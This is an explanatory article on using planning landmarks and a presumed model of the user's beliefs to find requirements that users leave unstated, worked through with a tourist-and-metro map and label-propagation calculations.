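# Using planning landmarks to find requirements a user assumed would be met anyway

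## Why users leave out what they think cannot be avoided

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with finding actions that lead from a starting situation to a goal. In planning, a landmark is a fact that is true at some point in every plan that reaches the goal. In *Ordered Landmarks in Planning*, Hoffmann, Porteous and Sebastia (2004) used landmarks to split a large task into smaller ones so that a planner could solve it faster. Landmarks also help an agent find things its user wanted but never asked for, because the user thought they would happen anyway.

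*Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2026) introduces the problem with a tourist who tells an agent, "Get me a plan to get to the art museum." The tourist does not know that the city has a metro, and so expects to travel above ground, over the river and through the city centre, which the tourist wants to see. The agent knows about the metro and knows that some roads are under construction, so it sends the tourist underground. The tourist reaches the museum without seeing the centre.

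It was reasonable for the tourist to leave out the centre. Every route to the museum on the tourist's map passes through it, so adding "by way of the centre" would not have ruled out any trips. The words would matter only because the agent's map, which the tourist has never seen, includes routes that avoid the centre.

### Forgotten, too obvious, or inevitable

People leave requirements out of instructions for at least three reasons, and it matters which one is at work, because the remedies differ.

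Sometimes a user forgets to mention a requirement. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (Sikes and Sreedharan, 2026) describes someone who asks a bank's chatbot to pay the rent, expecting it to schedule a credit card payment for the end of the month. The chatbot instead pays immediately from the checking account, which empties the account and triggers overdraft fees. If the user just forgot to mention the card, a simple "anything else I should know?" has a fair chance of reminding them.

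A user may also leave out a requirement because it seems too obvious to mention. *Implicit Intelligence* (2026), a benchmark for requirements that users expect but never state, gives the example of someone who turns on *Do Not Disturb* during a medical appointment but may still want calls from emergency contacts to come through. If asked, the user could say that the phone might block those calls too, but they count on a sensible helper to understand that it shouldn't. An agent can infer many of these requirements from general knowledge of what people in that situation tend to want.

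The tourist's case is different because the tourist cannot picture the trip without the city centre. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2023), in *Goal Alignment*, observe that nobody who orders tea specifies that it should contain water. They argue that a general check ("are you sure that is all you need?") is bound to fail for such omissions, because they come from what the user believes about the task, not from forgetting. A question about one particular fact can still work. They did not test this argument on people, but it is hard to see how the general check could succeed with the tourist, who would honestly answer "yes, that's all". "Do you mind missing the city centre?" would get a different reply. Tulli and colleagues rely on the same contrast in the 2025 preprint of the museum paper. They assume that users can recognise a state they want when the agent names it, but do not assume that users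 can list all such states in advance.

Landmark analysis helps find requirements that users leave out because they seem inevitable, as the city centre did to the tourist. The wording of an instruction rarely shows why a user left something out. The rent payer, for example, might have left out the credit card because they believed the chatbot could pay no other way, rather than because they forgot to mention it.

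Paul Grice's account of conversation explains why cooperative speakers leave out both the obvious and the inevitable. Under his maxims of quantity, as given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice*, speakers should be as informative as the exchange requires and no more. A tourist who believes that all routes cross the centre would give more information than required by insisting on crossing it.

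In *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined 100 recorded sessions between users and coding agents and found that 56% of the opening instructions left out requirements that later proved necessary. This figure covers omissions of every kind, so it doesn't measure how often users leave out requirements they think will be met anyway. It also includes requirements the user doesn't know about, which are not really omissions. In the paper's running example, a shop's checkout keeps timing out, and the owner asks for a module that retries the payment. The request logs show that most of the timed-out payments had gone through, so a naive retry would charge customers twice. The agent has to read the logs to find the missing requirement, because studying the owner's beliefs would not reveal it.

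### Planning tasks, plans and policies

An agent needs a precise description of the task to search systematically for requirements that seem inevitable. A planning task has a set of facts, such as "the tourist is at the hotel" or "the tourist holds a metro ticket", each of which is true or false at any moment. A state lists all the facts that are true, and any fact not listed is false. The task also specifies an initial state, a goal (the facts that must be true at the end) and the available actions.

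An action has preconditions, which must be true before anyone can take it; add effects, which it makes true; and delete effects, which it makes false. Riding the metro from the hotel to the museum has the preconditions "at the hotel" and "holds a ticket". It adds "at the museum" and deletes "at the hotel". In the notation of Hoffmann and colleagues, the result of taking action $a$ in state $s$ is

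$$Result(s, \langle a \rangle) = (s \cup add(a)) \setminus del(a) \quad \text{if } pre(a) \subseteq s,$$

and there is no result if a precondition is missing. A plan is a sequence of actions that someone can carry out one after another from the initial state and that ends in a state containing every goal fact. Nothing in that definition restricts what happens on the way. Both the walk through the centre and the metro ride are plans for "at the museum", and a planner that prefers short plans will take the metro.

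Plans of this sort assume that actions always have their intended effects. But in a Markov decision process (MDP), an action can lead to several next states, each with a known probability. For example, the train may come or the operator may cancel it. The traveller needs to know what to do in either case, so the solution is a policy, a rule that assigns an action to every state, rather than a fixed list of actions.

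Tulli and colleagues write their MDPs as $\langle S, A, T, s_0, \gamma, S_G \rangle$. Here $S$ contains every state and $A$ every action. Someone who takes action $a$ in state $s$ has a chance $T(s, a, s')$ of ending up in $s'$. The task starts in $s_0$ and ends on reaching any of the goal states, which make up $S_G$. The discount factor $\gamma$, which is at least 0 and below 1, makes a reward worth less the later it arrives. The only reward comes at the goal, so a policy scores better the more likely it is to get there and the sooner it does. Visiting the city centre along the way adds no reward. A goal-reaching trace is one possible run of a policy from the start to the goal, in which every step has a nonzero probability. Traces play the same role in an MDP as plans do in a planning task.

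### Landmarks and bottleneck states

A fact $L$ is a landmark if, in every plan $\langle a_1, \ldots, a_n \rangle$, $L$ is true in the initial state or after some action $a_i$. For example, suppose a locked flat has one door and no way in through the windows. You can get inside with your own key, with the neighbour's spare or with a locksmith's help. "The door is unlocked" is a landmark because it is true at some point in all of these plans. "You hold a key" is not a landmark, because the locksmith picks the lock.

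Hoffmann and colleagues point out some uninteresting consequences of the definition. Every fact in the initial state is a landmark, and so is every goal fact. If a task has no plan, every fact is a landmark, because a statement about all plans is trivially true when there are none. This last consequence can do real harm, because if an agent records a user's beliefs so badly that they make the goal unreachable, the analysis will report every fact as unavoidable.

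A bottleneck state is a complete state that every path from the start to the goal passes through. Suppose a footbridge is the only link between an island village and the mainland, and the state records only where the traveller is. Then "on the bridge" is a bottleneck state for anyone walking from the village to the mainland.

If the state also records whether the traveller is carrying an umbrella, "on the bridge with an umbrella" and "on the bridge without one" are different states, and a traveller who can pick up an umbrella or leave it at home can avoid either of them. The bridge then has no bottleneck state, but every traveller still crosses it, so "on the bridge" is still a landmark. Every fact that is true in a bottleneck state is a landmark, but a landmark need not be true in any bottleneck state. This distinction disappears in a maze, where a state is just a position, but it returns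 as soon as states include more detail, which is a good reason to prefer landmarks for realistic tasks.

Whether something is a landmark depends on the model, meaning the planning task as someone understands it. The agent acts on its own model but cannot inspect the user's, so it works with an estimate called the user's presumed model. The river crossing and the centre are unavoidable on the tourist's map but not on the agent's. For someone travelling by metro, the unavoidable places are stations and transfers.

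A user may know the layout of a place and be wrong only about what the robot can do there. In a scenario that Tulli and colleagues wrote for their user study, someone asks an office robot for coffee and expects the dark roast on the shelf without saying so. The light roast is in the fridge or the pantry, and the user believes that the robot can reach neither.

### What an agent may conclude from silence

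An implicit subgoal is a landmark of the user's actual model that the user wants achieved but did not state. We look for these subgoals among landmarks because a user who wants X and believes that every plan includes it has no reason to mention it. The absence of X from the request is therefore no evidence that the user does not want it.

Bayes' rule makes the point exact. Write $W$ for "the user wants X" and $N$ for "the request does not mention X". Then

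$$\frac{P(W \mid N)}{P(\neg W \mid N)} = \frac{P(N \mid W)}{P(N \mid \neg W)} \times \frac{P(W)}{P(\neg W)}.$$

How much silence reveals about what people want depends on the first fraction on the right, which compares how often people who want X leave it out with how often people who don't want X do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30 of 100 tourists going to the museum want to see the city centre. If they all know about the metro, most of those 30 will say so, perhaps 24. The other 6 are among the 76 tourists who don't mention the centre, so about 8% of the silent tourists want to see it. If instead all 100 believe that every route crosses the centre, none of them mentions it, the fraction equals 1, and 30% of the silent tourists want to see it. An agent that takes silence for indifference will then act as if only 8% do.

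The user's silence leaves the estimate at 30%, where it started. Being a landmark of the user's presumed model makes X only a candidate for an implicit subgoal. On the tourist's map, the river crossing is as unavoidable as the centre, but nothing in the story suggests that the tourist cares about the river. In the preprint, Tulli and colleagues listed both as bottlenecks of the expected route. The published version adds that the tourist wanted to visit the centre, which no calculation on the map could have shown. A different tourist, who hated crowds and was putting up with the centre to get to the museum, would have made the same request in the same words and been delighted with the metro.

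Users cannot solve this problem by wording their requests more carefully. In *Expectation Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) study users who specify a reward function, a numerical score for the agent to maximise, based on their beliefs about the agent. Such a score can be right in the user's model and wrong in the agent's. In their example, one switch leads to a safe state and another to an unsafe state, and a supervisor has mixed them up. Any score that produces the safe outcome in the supervisor's model makes the agent press the wrong switch, so no score is right in both models. The tourist could likewise reread the museum request and find nothing to correct.

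The same paper also describes the opposite omission, in which people don't forbid something because they believe it is impossible, such as a household robot jumping onto the table. Landmarks don't help find these requirements, because a landmark is something that must be true at some point, whereas here the user wants something never to be true.

For the omissions that landmarks can reach, the agent has to make the first move, because the user sees nothing to raise. The procedure has five steps:

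1. Write down two models of the task, the agent's own and the user's presumed model.
2. Extract the landmarks of the user's presumed model. These are the candidates.
3. Compare them with the agent's model, and set aside any candidate that is a landmark there too, since every plan the agent could choose will meet it.
4. Test whether one plan or policy of the agent can meet all the remaining candidates on the way to the goal. If so, the agent can follow it without asking anything: the tourist gets off the metro in the centre, walks across it and carries on.
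5. If not, ask the user about particular candidates by name, until the agent knows that it can meet everything the user wants or that it cannot.

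## Writing down the agent's model and the user's presumed model

Each model is a complete planning task with its own facts, initial state, goal and actions. The calculations in later sections use the small pair of models below. The pair is loosely based on a scenario from the user study by Tulli and colleagues, in which people wanted to visit a museum and expected to pass the port because they believed they would need a ferry.

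A tourist at a hotel asks an agent how to get to the museum. The tourist has an old guidebook, which shows a ferry that no longer runs and leaves out a metro that has since opened. The agent's map is up to date.

| Connection | User's map | Agent's map |
|---|---|---|
| Walk between hotel and market | yes | yes |
| Walk between hotel and beach | yes | yes |
| Walk between market and port | yes | yes |
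| Walk between beach and port | yes | yes |
| Board the ferry at the port | yes | no |
| Ride the ferry to the old town | yes | no |
| Walk from old town to museum | yes | yes |
| Metro from hotel to station | no | yes |
| Metro from station to old town | no | yes |
| Metro from station to museum | no | yes |

The first four walks go both ways, so each of those rows stands for two actions. The other connections go one way. There are eight facts, one for each place the tourist can be, counting the ferry as a place. Exactly one fact is true at a time, so a state is the tourist's position. Each action has being at its starting place as its precondition and delete effect, and being at its destination as its add effect. On both maps the tourist starts at the hotel and the goal is "at the museum".

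### What the two models can disagree about

Two people's versions of a planning task can differ in any part. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) breaks a task into separate statements, such as "the initial state includes this fact", "moving has this precondition" or "moving costs this much". The difference between two models is then the set of statements that appear in only one of them. The city maps differ by five whole actions, two for the ferry and three for the metro.

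Tulli and colleagues allow fewer differences between the two models, which share the states, actions, initial state and goal and differ only in their transitions (what each action leads to). Differences in transitions can still represent other mistakes or gaps in the user's knowledge. If the user has never heard of the metro, the user's model can include a metro ride that leaves the tourist standing at the hotel. A false belief about the initial state can be represented by giving both models an extra starting state and a single action, "begin", which leads to the real situation in the agent's model and to the imagined one in the user's. The imagined situation then becomes a bottleneck state, so the agent must avoid asking whether the user wants it.

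Giving both models the same goal leaves out cases where the agent misunderstands the request itself, but these seem to be fairly rare. Balyo and Chrpa (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, had six language models translate video game testers' informal goals into PDDL, the standard language for planning tasks. All six were right more than 92% of the time, and the best reached 96%. Some of the failures came from ambiguous wording.

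Requiring the user and agent to share states is the more serious restriction, because the user may care about something that the agent's model doesn't record. Suppose the tourist looks forward to walking along the sea wall, but the agent's map has no sea wall. The agent cannot check whether its route includes the wall and cannot know to ask. Mechergui and Sreedharan let both the actions and the initial state differ, but they too assume that user and agent describe the world with the same facts, and they note that most work in the area makes the same assumption. A user who knows fewer facts than the agent causes no trouble, because the unknown facts never become true in the user's model.

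### A set-up borrowed from explaining plans

The idea of giving a planner a second model for the person it works with comes from research on explanation. Chakraborti and colleagues objected that planners explained their plans using their own model, as if the listener shared it. In their account, a plan puzzles someone when it is not the best plan in that person's model. Their example is the Fetch, a wheeled robot that has to tuck in its arm and crouch before it drives, or it may topple over. An operator who doesn't know this expects it to pick up a block, drive and put the block down, so the tucking looks pointless.

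Chakraborti and colleagues call the remedy model reconciliation. The robot searches for a small set of changes to the person's model that would make the robot's plan optimal in that model, then tells the person about them. In the Fetch example, the only change needed is to add that driving requires a tucked arm.

Landmark analysis uses the same pair of models, but it treats the person's beliefs as evidence about what the person left unsaid, whereas model reconciliation treats those beliefs as mistakes to correct. In model reconciliation, the explanation is complete once the tourist hears about the metro and the direct ride to the museum makes sense, even though the ride may skip the old town that the tourist was looking forward to.

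The presumed model has to capture what the user believes the agent can do, which may differ from what the user believes they can do themselves. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), a book on planning with people's beliefs in mind, separates these two sets of beliefs. They coincide for the tourist, who will do the travelling. But someone who sends a robot for coffee may know that they can open the fridge themselves and still believe that the robot can't.

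### Writing the model by hand, or editing the agent's own

Chakraborti and colleagues assumed that the robot already had the person's model in PDDL, but in practice someone has to write it. A designer can write one model for a whole group of users who probably share a misconception, such as everyone with the same guidebook, and can check it line by line. Asking each user to write out their own beliefs is much less practical. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) calls this unrealistic for assistive robots because it would be too cumbersome for the people the robots help.

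The user's presumed model is usually easier to write by starting from the agent's model and undoing whatever the user is unlikely to know. In an example from *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, a robot searches a damaged building while a commander directs it from outside. Both start with the blueprint. The robot then discovers blocked corridors and gaps in collapsed walls, so its model changes while the commander's does not. The robot's model from before it went in is therefore a good first estimate of the commander's. Editing the agent's model also guarantees that the two models use the same facts.

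To create test users, Mechergui and Sreedharan randomly deleted preconditions and delete effects from the agent's model. When the agent knows little about the user, the book suggests a similar shortcut of assuming that the user's model is a simplified version of the agent's, with some facts left out. Both methods remove parts of the agent's model, so the resulting user believes that the agent can do everything it really can, and perhaps more.

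If the user's model only removes obstacles from the agent's model, comparing the two models can never reveal a lost landmark. Every plan that works for the agent also works in the user's model. A landmark in the user's model is a fact that is true at some point in every plan that works there, including all of the agent's plans. The actions in those plans add the same facts in both models, so the fact is also true at some point whenever the agent carries out one of them, which makes it a landmark for the agent too.

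The original uses had different goals. Mechergui and Sreedharan were looking for facts that the user wanted to be true at the end, and the book's aim was to generate explanations. Finding lost landmarks requires at least some edits that take options away from the user, such as removing an action, removing an add effect or adding a precondition. Removing the metro is one such edit.

### Keeping several possible models

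The agent may not know whether the tourist has heard of the metro, or still believes in the ferry. It can mark these parts of the model as uncertain and keep every combination. With $k$ uncertain parts there are $2^k$ possible models. In the damaged building, four doubts about the commander's beliefs give 16 models. If the agent can put a probability $p_i$ on each uncertain part, the probability of one particular model $M$ is

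$$P(M) = \prod_{i \in M} p_i \times \prod_{i \notin M} (1 - p_i),$$

where the first product covers the uncertain parts that $M$ includes and the second covers those it leaves out.

Suppose the ferry and the metro count as one part each, and the agent thinks it 90% likely that the tourist believes there is a ferry and 20% likely that the tourist knows about the metro. The user's map in the table, which has the ferry but not the metro, then has a probability of 0.9 × 0.8 = 72%. A map with both services has 18%, and a map with only the metro has 2%. The remaining 8% belongs to a map with neither, on which the tourist can't reach the museum at all. The agent should discard that map, since someone who asks for a way to the museum presumably believes there is one. This raises the probability of the user's map to 78%. The formula treats the doubts as independent, which is questionable here because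 a tourist with an old guidebook is likely to be wrong about both services.

Tulli and colleagues take a set of possible user models as input and collect the bottleneck states of all of them. They call this a weak assumption because the set may even be infinite and contain every model that the shared states can express. The calculation would still be finite, because a finite number of states and actions allows only finitely many combinations of possible transitions. Whether a state is a bottleneck depends only on which transitions are possible, not on how probable they are.

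But a set that wide would be useless. For any state, it contains a model in which every route to the goal passes through that state, so every state would become a candidate. With an assumption this weak, the agent would have to ask about all of them. *Model-Free Model Reconciliation* (2019) raises the same problem for explanations. An agent with a set of possible models must either ask the user a lot of questions or explain enough to cover every possibility.

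When the doubts concern only preconditions, delete effects or the existence of whole actions, the agent can check just the strictest model instead of all $2^k$. That model includes every doubtful obstacle and no doubtful action, so by the argument about removed obstacles, it has every landmark that any other model in the set has. This shortcut works only if the goal is still reachable in the strictest model. In the city it isn't, because the strictest map has neither ferry nor metro.

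### Learning from what the user does and says

An agent could try to infer the user's beliefs from their behaviour instead of guessing. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) assumes that people who perform poorly may be acting sensibly given a mistaken understanding of how things work. Its algorithm looks for the understanding that makes the observed actions most likely. In a study with 12 people playing *Lunar Lander*, a game about landing a spacecraft, the algorithm found a model that explained the players' steering better than the game's real physics did.

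The method requires knowing what people were trying to achieve when they were observed. Reddy and colleagues report that without this knowledge, learning the correct beliefs usually becomes too difficult. This requirement is awkward when the aim is to find unstated wishes. For example, a tourist who has walked by way of the port on every previous visit may have known no other route, or may love the port. The trips look the same in both cases, so an agent that assumes one explanation in order to learn the tourist's beliefs has already assumed whether the tourist wants to pass the port.

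Even when people's goals are known, several sets of beliefs often fit the same actions. Given people's actions on only one task, the algorithm could infer that they expect every action to bring them closer to the target. Reddy and colleagues therefore used several tasks, and also tried restricting the beliefs to outcomes that some real action could produce from the same position. That restriction would rule out the ferry, because the agent's map has direct routes from the port only to the market and the beach.

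*Explainable Human-AI Interaction* points out that people's past behaviour reflects what they think they can do themselves, so it cannot by itself show what they expect of a robot. This makes the user's presumed model harder to write down when the agent, rather than the user, will do the work.

What users say can be more revealing. "When does the last ferry leave?" shows that the tourist believes there is a ferry, whether or not they want to ride it. *Does Your AI Agent Get You?* (Tang, Vasileiou and Yeoh, 2025) updates a probability distribution over possible user models during a conversation. After each argument, the models in which it holds share a total probability $p$, which reflects how convinced the user is, and the other models share $1 - p$. In the paper's worked example, eight models start at 12.5% each. The user is fairly confident in an argument that holds in two of them, which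 the method converts to $p \approx 0.67$. Those two rise to about 33.5% each, and the other six fall to about 5.5% each.

Tang and colleagues tested this method on conversations between 184 people and an AI assistant about whether a fictional venue would suit a company event. They report that it outperformed earlier methods for estimating users' beliefs from arguments. However, participants chose their replies from three prepared options. The method also assumes a shared vocabulary, so a real tourist's remarks would first need to be translated into statements about the map.

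Some learned substitutes for a user model can't be used to compute landmarks. *Model-Free Model Reconciliation* uses simple feedback to train a predictor of how people will react to explanations. That may be enough for generating explanations, but landmarks are computed from preconditions and effects, which the predictor doesn't have.

### Having a language model draft it

Language models have become good at writing planning models from plain descriptions, at least when they can check their work. *Automating Domain Model Generation and Refinements for LLM-Symbolic Planning* (Liu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) tested two language models on ten standard planning domains, giving them the names of the actions but not the preconditions and effects. When the language models wrote each domain in a single pass, a planner could solve 53% of the test problems using DeepSeek-v4-flash's versions and 71%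 using GPT-5-mini's. A procedure that checks each action, then revises the draft when planners fail on a sample problem, raised these figures to 95% and 93%.

A few errors can still make a large model fail on most problems. Barman, a bartending domain, has 109 preconditions and effects. GPT-5-mini's refined drafts contained more than 90% of them, yet only a third of the Barman problems were solvable. The other methods in the comparison solved none.

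*PDDLCoder* (Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter test, running the resulting plans in a simulator. Its agent, which decides when to check and revise its files, produced working plans for 89.6% of 106 problems, compared with at most 45.3% for earlier methods of writing PDDL. The result depended heavily on the language model. With Gemma 4 31b in place of DeepSeek v4 Flash, 31 of the problems ended with a plan that the planner accepted but that failed in the simulator. One common mistake was to let a robot move a ring from underneath another ring. With a precondition like this missing, a landmark analysis would not show that the upper ring has to come off first.

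Both tests can miss the opposite mistake, such as leaving the beach out of a draft of the user's map. A planner would still find the way through the market, and the plan would still work, but the market would wrongly look unavoidable. *Model Space Reasoning as Search in Feedback Space for Planning Domain Generation* (2026) uses the landmarks and plans of example problems as feedback for correcting a language model's drafts. This could catch such mistakes, provided someone already knows the right landmarks.

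A more basic problem is that Liu, Kong and colleagues and Laule and colleagues scored the drafts on how well they served the real task. A good draft of the tourist's model has to repeat the tourist's mistakes, including a ferry that doesn't run and leaving out the metro. High accuracy on real domains is weak evidence that a language model can do this. Tulli and colleagues mention language models as possible stand-ins for user models, but leave this to future work.

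It may be better to ask the language model only for the differences between the two models. In *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, a language model uses a user's question and the robot's own records to predict where the user's model differs from the robot's, without writing out the user's model in full. An agent looking for landmarks could apply such predictions to its own model as edits. For the city, there would be five edits, few enough for a designer to check by eye.

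## Extracting landmarks from a model

Once the agent has the user's presumed model, it can work out what the user believes is unavoidable. In the basic test for whether a fact is a landmark, the agent removes every action that adds the fact, then looks for a plan that uses only the remaining actions. If no such plan exists, every plan in the full model must use one of the removed actions, so the fact is a landmark. If one exists, it reaches the goal without ever making the fact true, so the fact isn't a landmark.

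Karpas and Richter (2010) give this test as an exact criterion in their conference tutorial *Landmarks*. The test is needed only for facts that are initially false, because facts in the initial state are landmarks by definition.

On the tourist's map, which has the ferry but no metro, two actions add "at the port": the walk from the market and the walk from the beach. Without them, the tourist can walk between the hotel, the market and the beach but can't board the ferry, so "at the port" is a landmark. Two actions also add "at the market": the walk from the hotel and the walk back from the port. Without those, the tourist can still reach the ferry by way of the beach, so "at the market" isn't a landmark.

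A tourist who wants to see the market therefore has a reason to say so, while one who wants to see the port doesn't.

### Ignoring what actions undo

The exact test requires solving a full planning problem for each fact, which can take far too long. Most extraction methods therefore use the delete relaxation, a simplified task in which actions never make a fact false. In the relaxed version of the city task, a tourist who walks from the hotel to the market is still at the hotel as well.

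This makes it easy to check whether the goal is reachable. The check starts with a collection of the facts in the initial state. It finds every action whose preconditions are all in the collection, adds the add effects of those actions, and repeats until nothing new appears. The relaxed task has a plan exactly when the final collection contains every goal fact.

Hoffmann and colleagues combine this shortcut with the basic test. To test a fact $L$, they replace the action set $A$ with

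$$A_L = \{(pre(a), add(a), \emptyset) \mid a \in A,\ L \notin add(a)\},$$

which leaves out every action that adds $L$ and empties the delete effects of the rest. If the goal is unreachable with $A_L$, then $L$ is a landmark of the original task. The reason is that any real plan that avoided $L$ would also work in the relaxed task, where actions have the same preconditions and never take anything away.

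An agent can run this test on every fact in the user's presumed model. Every fact that passes is a real landmark of that model, but some real landmarks may fail, because the relaxed task can contain shortcuts that no real plan could take. The city has no such shortcuts. Each action there has only one precondition, so being in two places at once never allows a trip that would otherwise be impossible.

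### Working back from the goal

Back-chaining starts from the goal and shows why each landmark is unavoidable. Every goal fact is a landmark. If a landmark is false at the start and all the actions that add it share a precondition, that precondition is also a landmark, because it has to be true whichever of the actions a plan uses.

On the tourist's map, only the walk from the old town adds "at the museum", so "at the old town" is a landmark. Only the ferry ride leads to the old town, so "on the ferry" is also a landmark. Only boarding at the port puts the tourist on the ferry, so "at the port" is another. The chain stops there because the two walks that lead to the port start from different places and share no precondition.

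Back-chaining finds more landmarks if it considers only the actions that could make a landmark true for the first time. Hoffmann and colleagues illustrate this with a parcel that has to reach the airport of its own city. A truck or any plane could unload it there. But the parcel can't get onto a plane before it has been at the airport, so it must first arrive by truck. "The parcel is in the truck" is therefore a landmark, even though unloading from a plane doesn't require it.

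Finding exactly which actions could come first is as hard as planning itself, so Hoffmann and colleagues approximate. They count how many rounds of relaxed reachability each fact takes to appear, and keep only the actions that can add it soonest. This can produce false landmarks. In their example, a driver can go from A to D through E, or by a longer road through B and C. The road through E takes fewer rounds, so the procedure wrongly produces E as a candidate landmark. Hoffmann and colleagues therefore check each candidate with the relaxed removal test, which E fails.

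Richter, Helmert and Westphal (2008), in *Landmarks Revisited*, use a safer approximation from earlier work by Porteous and Cresswell. For a landmark $B$, they compute every fact reachable in the relaxed task without using any action that adds $B$. They treat an action as possibly the first to add $B$ if it adds $B$ and all its preconditions are among those facts. The resulting set may include actions that could never be first, but it includes every action that could, so any precondition they all share is a landmark.

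### When a plan must include one of several facts

Every route on the tourist's map passes through the market or the beach, but neither place is on every route. "At the market or at the beach" is a disjunctive landmark, meaning a set of facts at least one of which is true at some point in every plan.

To find disjunctive landmarks, Richter and colleagues choose one precondition from each action that could first achieve a known landmark. Every plan must use one of those actions, so at least one of the chosen facts must be true at some point. For the port, the method takes "at the market" from one walk and "at the beach" from the other.

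It can then continue back-chaining from the pair. Four walks lead to the market or the beach, two from the hotel and two from the port. But the tourist can't reach the port without first visiting the market or the beach, so the first walk to either place must start at the hotel. Both walks from the hotel share the precondition "at the hotel", which brings the chain back to the start. If every guest had to pass through a gate to leave the hotel, the same step would find the gate. Ordinary back-chaining would miss it because it stops at the port.

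Disjunctive landmarks matter for unstated requirements because a user may want something that several places offer. Suppose the tourist wants an ice cream on the way and knows that both the market and the beach have a stall. The tourist expects to pass a stall whichever way they walk, so they don't mention the ice cream. If the agent then plans a trip by metro, which passes neither stall, the tourist won't get one. An agent that considers only single facts would miss this risk.

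The number of possible disjunctions grows quickly, so Richter and colleagues keep only disjunctions of at most four facts, all of the same kind (for example, all about where the tourist is). *The LAMA Planner* (Richter and Westphal, 2010) describes a system, LAMA, that works the same way. When a parcel can fly on either of two planes, LAMA records "in plane 1 or in plane 2" as a landmark.

LAMA also rejects a new disjunction if it shares a fact with a landmark already on the list. This loses no information when the shared fact is itself a landmark, because that fact implies the disjunction. But if "market or beach" is on the list, LAMA would also reject "market or pier", which could matter to a different user. LAMA applies the rule to keep its list simple, but an agent looking for unstated wishes has good reason to keep both disjunctions.

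LAMA also has a second way to find landmarks that works well on maps. It describes a state with variables that can take several values, such as the tourist's position, and draws a graph of how each variable can change. If removing a value cuts every path from the starting value to a landmark value, the removed value is also a landmark. For the tourist's position, this graph is the city map. Removing the port cuts the hotel off from the museum, so the port is a landmark, but the tourist can still reach the museum without the market.

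### Passing labels forward

Zhu and Givan (2003), in *Landmark Extraction via Planning Graph Propagation*, work in the opposite direction, from the start towards the goal. They label each fact with itself and everything that must become true before it can. The goal's label is then the list of landmarks, so they don't need to test facts one at a time.

Keyder, Richter and Helmert (2010), in *Sound and Complete Landmarks for And/Or Graphs*, write the labels as equations. A fact in the initial state has only itself in its label. For any other fact $f$ and for each action $a$,

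$$LM(f) = \{f\} \cup \bigcap_{a:\, f \in add(a)} LM(a), \qquad LM(a) = \bigcup_{p \in pre(a)} LM(p).$$

An action needs all of its preconditions, so its label is the union of their labels. A fact needs only one of the actions that add it, so its label is the intersection of those actions' labels. If the goal contains several facts, the landmarks are the union of their labels.

The procedure for solving the equations first gives every fact outside the initial state a label containing all the facts in the model. It then applies the equations repeatedly until the labels stop shrinking. On the tourist's map, the full label has eight facts. Only the hotel starts with a short label, because the tourist starts there.

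The walks from the hotel and from the port both lead to the market. At first, the walk from the hotel has the label {hotel}, while the label of the walk from the port still contains all eight facts. The two labels share only the hotel, so the market's label becomes {hotel, market}. In the same way, the beach's label becomes {hotel, beach}.

The port is where the two routes meet:

$$LM(\text{port}) = \{\text{port}\} \cup (\{\text{hotel, market}\} \cap \{\text{hotel, beach}\}) = \{\text{hotel, port}\}.$$

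The market and the beach drop out here because each is on only one of the two routes. There is only one route from the port onwards, so each new label adds one place to the previous one.

| Fact | Actions that add it | Final label |
|---|---|---|
| At the hotel | (true at the start) | hotel |
| At the market | Walk from hotel or port | hotel, market |
| At the beach | Walk from hotel or port | hotel, beach |
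| At the port | Walk from market or beach | hotel, port |
| On the ferry | Board at the port | hotel, port, ferry |
| At the old town | Ride the ferry | hotel, port, ferry, old town |
| At the museum | Walk from old town | hotel, port, ferry, old town, museum |
| At the station | None | all eight facts |

A second pass changes nothing, so the calculation is finished. Apart from the start and the goal, the museum's label contains the port, the ferry and the old town, which are the candidates for implicit subgoals. The station keeps its full label because nothing on the tourist's map leads there.

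Starting with full labels matters because the equations can have more than one solution. On this map, they also hold if the hotel is missing from every label except its own. The market's label would then be just {market}, because {hotel} and {port} have nothing in common, and the port's would be {port}, because {market} and {beach} have nothing in common. Keyder and colleagues prove that the largest solution is the correct one for the relaxed task. Starting with full labels and only shrinking them leads to that solution. Losing the hotel from the other labels would do little harm here, since everyone knows the tourist starts there, but the smaller solution would also lose the gate in front of the hotel.

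### Landmarks that no later step needs

Labels pass through preconditions, so the goal's label contains only causal landmarks. A causal landmark is either a goal or a fact that every plan uses as a precondition of some action. An incidental landmark is a fact that every plan makes true, but that is not a goal and that at least one plan never uses as a precondition.

*Planning and Optimization*, a university lecture course (Helmert and Röger, 2023), gives a small example with six facts, $a$ to $f$, of which $a$, $b$ and $e$ are true at the start. One action requires $a$, adds $c$, $d$ and $e$, and deletes $b$. Another requires $d$ and $e$, adds $f$, and deletes $a$. The goal is $e$ and $f$, and the only plan is to take these two actions in that order. All six facts are landmarks, but $b$ and $c$ are incidental because no action requires them and neither is part of the goal.

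Zhu and Givan see an advantage in their method's rejection of incidental landmarks, which can mislead a planner. For example, in a block-stacking task, "the hand is full" may be unavoidable without helping the planner choose which block to pick up.

Label propagation leaves out facts that no later step requires, which is a serious drawback for finding unstated wishes. Suppose the ferry ride also adds the fact "has seen the harbour from the water". Nothing later in the trip requires this fact, so it never enters the museum's label, but the view may be what the tourist is looking forward to. The relaxed removal test does identify the fact as a landmark, because the museum can't be reached without the ferry ride. An agent that uses label propagation should therefore also run the removal test on the facts that the museum's label leaves out.

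A version of label propagation can also find some incidental landmarks. Keyder and colleagues let an action's label include the action itself, so the goal's label also lists the actions that every plan needs. Everything those actions add is a landmark. This finds the harbour view if only one action provides it. If two ferry lines had the same view, neither ride would be necessary, and only the removal test would find the view.

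### The order in which landmarks come

Extraction methods can also find the order in which landmarks must become true. Richter and Westphal define three orderings that hold in every plan:

- In a natural ordering, $A$ is true at some time before $B$.
- In a necessary ordering, $A$ is true immediately before $B$ every time $B$ becomes true.
- In a greedy-necessary ordering, $A$ is true immediately before $B$ becomes true for the first time, but perhaps not on later occasions.

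The port has a necessary ordering before the ferry, because the tourist can board nowhere else. The hotel has only a greedy-necessary ordering before "market or beach", because the first visit to either place must start from the hotel, but the tourist can later return to one of them from the port.

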